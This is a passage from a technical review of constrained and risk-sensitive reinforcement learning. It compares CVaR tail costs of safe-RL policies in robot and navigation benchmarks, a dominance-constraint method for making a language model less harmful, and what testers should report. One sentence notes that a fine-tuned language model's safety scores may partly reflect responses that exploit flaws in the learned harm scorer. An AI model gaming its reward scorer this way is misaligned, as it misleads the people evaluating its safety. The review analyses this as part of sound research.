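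Mestres and colleagues trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk, squat and crawl in simulation, with limits on quantities such as body height and tilt, using five seeds per method. Plain PPO, trained on the same reward, broke the limits far more often. On squatting, RSGF-RL was safer than PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and earned about the same reward. PPO with a fixed safety penalty did equally well with the right penalty weight, but that weight depended heavily on the task. The results followed the same pattern for a small Crazyflie drone trained to hover at changing targets among moving obstacles. The policies then ran on the real robots without further training, and the drone avoided obstacles and stayed inside its arena. These hardware runs are demonstrations and do not establish a violation rate for the real robots.

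Nor does the theory supply one, because the experiments did not meet its conditions. To estimate V within an error e at each update, with failure probability φ split between V and its gradient, the theorem asks for at least

2B² ln(4/φ) / e²

episodes, where B is the largest possible total in one episode. With 500 steps, an error of 0.05 and the earlier value of φ = 0.00005, this is about two billion episodes per update. Constraining the unsafe event directly would reduce B to 1 and the requirement to about 9,000, although a second condition, for the gradient, asks for more in both cases. The cost that is easier to learn from is thus much harder to certify.

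### Dominance constraints for language models

When Chittepu and colleagues train language models, the "cost" is the learned harmfulness score of a single response. This cost is not summed over steps, and its distribution describes how the score varies across prompts and sampled responses.

To test Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to follow instructions and used it as the reference policy. They then used human comparisons of pairs of responses to train one model to score helpfulness and another to score harmfulness. The baseline, Safe RLHF, maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on the average harmfulness score. RAD replaces that limit with a constraint on the measure described earlier, which adds up the gaps at the quantiles where the new model's cost is below the reference model's. This total had to be at least 10.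 For a fair comparison, Safe RLHF had to bring its average cost down to −10, since the reference model's average was about zero.

Training follows the usual loop, with a multiplier that rises while the total gap is too small. The gradient is a sum of quantile gradients. Each term has the correct sign, since it rewards responses with a cost at or below its quantile. Like TQPO, the method leaves out the density at each quantile. With one quantile, this changes only the gradient's length, but with more than one it also changes the direction, because the densities differ. The true gradient would give more weight to quantiles where the density is low, often those in the tail.

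The designer can restore some of that emphasis by weighting the quantiles. Chittepu and colleagues tried seven sets of weights, with three seeds each. They measured the share of safe responses to held-out prompts and then used GPT-4o-mini to compare responses to harmful requests from a separate set, HarmBench.

| Training method | Safe responses | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | Tie | More harmful |
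|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 55% | – | – | – |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – | – |
| RAD, worst 10% only (CVaR) | 97% | 29% | 47% | 25% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28% | 52% | 20% |
| RAD, power weights | 96% | 30% | 49% | 21% |
| RAD, Wang weights | 96% | 25% | 50% | 26% |
| RAD, linear weights | 94% | 34% | 37% | 29% |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38% | 22% | 40% |
| RAD, near the 0.9-quantile only | 88% | 40% | 29% | 32% |

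Five of the seven versions produced a higher share of safe responses than Safe RLHF and two produced a lower share, although the paper calls the improvement consistent. The four best all emphasise the upper quantiles. The CVaR version reduced the tail, but its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's and its responses were less helpful.

The shares of responses rated safe come from the same harmfulness model that guided training, so they may partly reflect responses that exploit the model's mistakes. On HarmBench, a more independent test, the advantage over Safe RLHF was modest. The CVaR version's advantage was four percentage points, with standard deviations of seven to eight points between training runs.

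## Testing trained policies in their worst episodes

A policy keeps changing during training, so costs logged then are a poor guide to the final policy's safety. For *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming froze each trained policy and ran it for 100 new episodes of 1,000 steps on Safety Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 25. The policy always took its average action instead of sampling one, and every navigation episode had a new layout. They estimated CVaR 0.1 by averaging the undiscounted costs of the ten highest-cost episodes, and called a policy tail-safe if that average was at most 25.

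Judging a policy by its worst episodes is a stricter test than Safety Gymnasium's own. The benchmark is designed around limits on expected cumulative cost, as *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, and most papers report only the mean cost.

The first test covered five standard algorithms that constrain average cost. Three (SAC-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian) use a Lagrange multiplier. The other two, CPO and FOCOPS, search for the best small policy change that keeps the expected cost within the limit. In PointGoal1 and the harder PointGoal2, a simple robot must reach goals without touching hazards. In PointButton1, it must press the right button among moving obstacles.

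| Task | Algorithm | Reward | Mean cost | CVaR 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
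| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

In the worst tenth of episodes, the safety cost was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. CPO on PointGoal1 is the only case in the table with a safe average and an unsafe tail. Its ten worst episodes account for 13.9 of the mean cost of 19, so the other 90 averaged less than 6. The other eight rows also exceed the limit on average, so reporting the mean cost would have shown the violations.

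In a later test on PointPush1, where the robot pushes a box to a goal, SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8 and a CVaR 0.1 of 76, and another method had a mean of 20 and a CVaR 0.1 of 204. CVaR 0.1 can be at most ten times the mean, and both policies were close to that maximum, so nearly all their cost came from the worst tenth of episodes.

### Stricter constraints on the navigation tasks

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four families of stronger constraints on PointGoal1 and PointButton1, in 38 training runs:

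- maximising reward only in states from which a critic predicts that the agent can stay safe (13 runs);
- adding the remaining budget to the state, with a penalty in place of reward once it runs out (4 runs);
- adjusting the multiplier according to the tail of the ten most recent training episodes (12 runs);
- penalising each action by the upper quantiles of its predicted future cost (9 runs).

All four families failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost grew, reward on PointGoal1 fell towards zero while CVaR 0.1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, where only the last two families were tested, CVaR stayed between 200 and 420. Among the methods with a multiplier, only settings with a multiplier near zero kept a high reward, and their mean costs were far above the limit.

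A policy can earn no reward and still be dangerous, because a robot that drifts into a hazard and stays there incurs a cost at every remaining step. In the costliest navigation episodes, violations built up over long stretches. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards may lie in places the robot has to pass through, so that a penalty on cost also discourages the task itself.

Each of the 38 runs used a single seed. Only 17 policies went through the 100-episode test, all of them on PointGoal1 and one of them unconstrained. Evidence about the rest comes from training logs. The runs are good evidence that these settings fail, but weak evidence that no setting could succeed.

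### OQ-SAC on locomotion and navigation

The next experiment used optimistic quantile-CVaR SAC (OQ-SAC), which Tetteh and Fleming adapted from ORAC, the optimistic exploration method of McCarthy and colleagues. It has three reward critics and three cost critics, and each cost critic predicts 16 quantiles. The policy's penalty is the average of the four highest quantiles, which is a CVaR 0.25. As in ORAC, the agent explores by shifting its actions towards promising ones, but only while collecting data.

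Unlike ORAC, OQ-SAC keeps the multiplier constant. Its value is set for each task, between 20 and 30 for locomotion and between 0.06 and 0.15 for navigation. In one run with Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, training with an adaptive multiplier reached a logged reward of 2,715, but the final policy scored −628.

In the locomotion tasks, a robot incurs a cost of one whenever it moves too fast. Most results below are averages over three seeds, but OQ-SAC was run with five on Walker2d.

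| Task | OQ-SAC reward | OQ-SAC CVaR | SAC-Lag. reward | SAC-Lag. CVaR | PPO-Lag. reward | PPO-Lag. CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 | 3,146 | 581 |
| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 | 517 | 18 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 | 171 | 15 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 | 551 | 54 |
| PointGoal2 | 4.6 | 358 | −0.2 | 475 | 5.5 | 297 |
| PointButton1 | 1.2 | 397 | −2.6 | 245 | 7.0 | 242 |
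| CarButton1 | −0.7 | 468 | −0.3 | 331 | 4.0 | 419 |
| PointPush1 | −0.1 | 204 | 0.0 | 76 | 0.6 | 396 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe on every seed for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant. On Walker2d it passed on four seeds and failed on the fifth, with a CVaR of 28.3. SAC-Lagrangian passed on every seed for Ant and Walker2d. No method was tail-safe on any navigation task.

PPO-Lagrangian's mean CVaR is within the limit on Hopper and Ant, but at least one seed exceeded the limit on each. If Tetteh and Fleming had run only three of the five Walker2d seeds, they would have had a 40% chance of seeing no failures there.

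In the ablations, OQ-SAC still learned safe locomotion policies when either of its special components was removed, though no run removed both. One variant replaced the CVaR penalty with the mean predicted cost, and another removed the exploratory shift. Both variants were tail-safe on every seed for HalfCheetah and Hopper. On Hopper they also earned more reward than the full method, at 1,246 and 1,162 compared with 877.

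Ordinary algorithms could also produce tail-safe policies. With one seed, SAC-Lagrangian did so on HalfCheetah when the training limit on average cost was 10, and on Hopper when it was 5. PPO-Lagrangian did so on Hopper with a limit of 5, but none of the limits tested worked on HalfCheetah.

The mean costs help explain this. Averaged over seeds, OQ-SAC's mean cost was 2.4 or less on all four locomotion tasks, and by the same rule, a mean of 2.5 or less keeps CVaR 0.1 within 25. These policies had safe tails because they rarely broke the speed limit, and an agent can learn to stay within the limit without modeling the tail.

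### When the tail can be controlled

Tetteh and Fleming propose that the tail is controllable where safe, high-reward episodes are common. They ran individual OQ-SAC policies for 200 episodes each. Every HalfCheetah episode and 99.5% of the Walker2d episodes stayed within the cost limit, with median rewards above 2,900. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes earned almost no reward. On PointButton1, some safe episodes earned a high reward, but only 7% of all episodes were safe.

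Part of this account is true by definition, since a CVaR 0.1 within the limit requires at least 90% of episodes to be safe. A more useful test would measure how common safe, high-reward episodes are under one policy, then check whether further training can make its worst episodes safe. Tetteh and Fleming describe their finding as an association that is neither necessary nor sufficient for control.

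They also varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1, using OQ-SAC with one seed:

| Hazards | Reward | Episodes within the limit | CVaR 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 41 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 177 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397 |

With one hazard, safe episodes were common and earned as much reward as the others, but costs in the worst episodes were still too high. With two hazards, only six episodes exceeded the limit, but their average cost was at least 177. The policy's observed violation rate would satisfy a chance constraint that allows violations in 10% of episodes, even though its CVaR was more than four times the limit.

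No setting in this comparison was tail-safe, so the comparison does not show where control becomes possible. In the main experiments, all the successes were in locomotion tasks and none were in navigation tasks, so the effect of the cost pattern can't be separated from the other differences between the two kinds of task. Each CVaR estimate is also subject to sampling error because it uses only ten episodes.

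### Why a cost critic can miss the episode tail

The critics in these experiments learn discounted costs, while the test uses undiscounted episode totals. *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (2026) deals with the difference in units by converting the episode limit into a separate budget for the critic. Brahmanage and Kumar give a formula for such a conversion. With cost C so far and H − t steps left, the discounted limit is

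(b − C)/(H − t) × (1 − γ^(H−t))/(1 − γ).

The first factor is the remaining budget divided by the number of remaining steps, and the second is the sum of the discount weights over those steps. At the start of a 1,000-step episode with b = 25 and γ = 0.99, their product is 2.5.

The conversion is exact only if costs are spread evenly. Twenty violations in the next 20 steps have a discounted cost of 18, far above the converted limit of 2.5, although a total of 20 is within the episode limit. Discounting also removes most of the cost of distant violations until they are close, when the agent may have no safe way to avoid them.

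Past costs are a second source of error. A critic that receives only the current state makes the same prediction whether the episode has accumulated a cost of 0 or 24. The remedy is again to enlarge the state, as *Beyond CVaR* and *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) explain. The state needs to include the total cost so far and, with discounting, the accumulated discount.

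An agent can choose the wrong action even with a perfect estimate of the CVaR of future cost. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) explains that the CVaR of whole episodes is not time-consistent, meaning that which of two actions ranks as riskier can depend on when they are compared. Suppose the worst tenth of episodes are those that cost more than 25, and the current one has already cost 30. Every further unit of cost now adds equally to the episode CVaR, so the agent should choose the action with the lowest *average* further cost. Action A from the earlier example, which costs 10 on average, is then better than an action that always costs 11. But a critic that compares the CVaR 0.1 of future cost assigns 100 to A and 11 to the alternative, so the agent picks the alternative.

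WCSAC averages CVaR over states, as described earlier, which is another possible source of error. Tetteh and Fleming trained a version of WCSAC with a Gaussian critic and a penalty on the worst 10% of predicted discounted costs. It was tail-safe on HalfCheetah and Ant, but on Hopper its measured CVaR 0.1 was 180. The Gaussian shape or the fixed multiplier could also have caused this failure, and the experiment did not separate the three possible causes.

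### Other evaluations

Two evaluations partly contradict the result that tail costs can't be kept within the limit in navigation tasks. On a modified PointGoal1, ORAC, tested by McCarthy and colleagues, kept its CVaR 0.25 at the limit of 10. SAC-Lagrangian had a CVaR 0.25 of 31 and earned only slightly more reward, 35.1 compared with 32.8.

Their limit of 10 over 400 steps allows the same average cost per step as 25 over 1,000. But they enlarged the simulator's time step, trained for five million steps instead of one million, and measured a wider tail, so the two results are not directly comparable.

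In *SteinGate*, Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained six seeds per method for ten million steps on four navigation tasks, again with a limit of 25. Their method compares the costs of recent episodes with a reference distribution that the designer considers safe. If the mismatch is small, the next policy update optimizes only for reward. Otherwise, it optimizes only for lower cost. They counted how many episodes in the last fifth of training were within the limit, and averaged the reward over those episodes. EVO is Gao and colleagues' extreme-value method.

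| Task | CPO within limit | CPO reward | EVO within limit | EVO reward | SteinGate within limit | SteinGate reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 25.8% | 19.2 | 98.8% | 3.7 | 98.7% | 9.8 |
| CarGoal1 | 25.7% | 22.9 | 99.7% | 3.2 | 99.8% | 12.7 |
| PointCircle1 | 77.5% | 47.2 | 99.0% | 44.3 | 99.2% | 46.2 |
| CarCircle1 | 57.8% | 18.2 | 99.5% | 15.6 | 99.7% | 16.8 |

SteinGate's reward was about half of CPO's on the two goal tasks, but the difference was only 2% and 8% on the circle tasks. Navigation itself therefore does not explain the lower reward on the goal tasks. This fits Tetteh and Fleming's account, since even CPO often produced safe episodes with a high reward on the circle tasks.

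The percentages measure how often episodes exceed the limit, but not by how much. SteinGate's safety check also treats a cost of 26 and a cost of 1,000 alike, because it caps every cost at the limit of 25. On PointGoal1, 1.3% of SteinGate's episodes exceeded the limit. If the other episodes in the worst tenth cost 20 on average, those violations would have to average less than about 58 for CVaR 0.1, the mean cost of the worst tenth, to be within 25. The percentages also come from policies that were still training.

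Gao and colleagues report "zero constraint violations" for EVO, based on curves of average cost. Chemingui and colleagues counted individual episodes and found that between 0.3% and 1.2% of EVO's episodes exceeded the limit. Both results can be true, because the average cost can stay below the limit even when some episodes exceed it.

Frequency and severity can also point in opposite directions. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, studied policies that adapt to a new task from their record of past episodes, with no change to their parameters. They separate the average excess cost into two factors:

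E[max(G − b, 0)] = P(G > b) × E[G − b | G > b].

A-Lag makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely, and strengthens this effect after an episode that exceeds the cost limit. On Ant, it exceeded the limit in 18% of episodes, compared with 36% for the method it builds on. But when it did exceed the limit, it did so by about 12 on average instead of 6, so the average excess across all episodes was the same. On HalfCheetah, A-Lag had the lower mean cost but exceeded the limit more often, in 15.8% of episodes compared with 12.3%.

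Differences between training runs can be as large as the effect under study. In simulated driving, Tetteh and Fleming (2026, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*) added a reward bonus from a model that scores how well an image matches a description of safe driving. In the hardest setting, with ten seeds and 50 test episodes each, the bonus reduced the share of episodes with a cost above the limit of 25 from 39.2% to 26.0%. The share with a cost above 100 fell from 31.6% to 19.4%, so most violations were more than four times the limit, with or without the bonus.

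Resampling whole training runs gives a 95% interval of 3.2 to 21.8 percentage points for the second reduction. Treating all 500 episodes per method as independent would narrow it to about 7 to 17.5 points. Retraining the same configuration changed the share of episodes above 100 by about eight points. Some of the improvement may also come from inactivity, because 29% of episodes with the bonus had no cost and very little reward, compared with 5% without it. In the easiest setting, the bonus made driving more dangerous, raising the share of episodes above 100 from 14.0% to 32.7%.

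### What a tester should report

For each method and task, a tester should report:

- **Mean cost and mean reward**, from the same episodes. Mean reward among the safe episodes shows whether the policy is safe only when it does nothing.
- **The share of episodes above the limit**, with a binomial interval for each trained policy. Six violations in 100 episodes give a 95% upper bound of about 11.5%, which is too high to confirm a 10% chance constraint. The share above a higher threshold, such as four times the limit, gives a first indication of severity. If any cost at all means a catastrophe, the share of episodes with a nonzero cost matters most. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that a positive limit is the wrong requirement for such tasks.
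- **CVaR of the undiscounted episode cost**, with the tail fraction and the number of episodes in the tail. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, also measures how long violations last, because a violation rate alone does not distinguish a brief lapse from a sustained one.
- **All of these results for each training seed**, including failed runs. Intervals for a comparison between methods should resample seeds as well as episodes.
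- **The test conditions**: the cost limit, the episode length, the number of training steps, any changes to the simulator, and whether the policy acted at random or took its average action.
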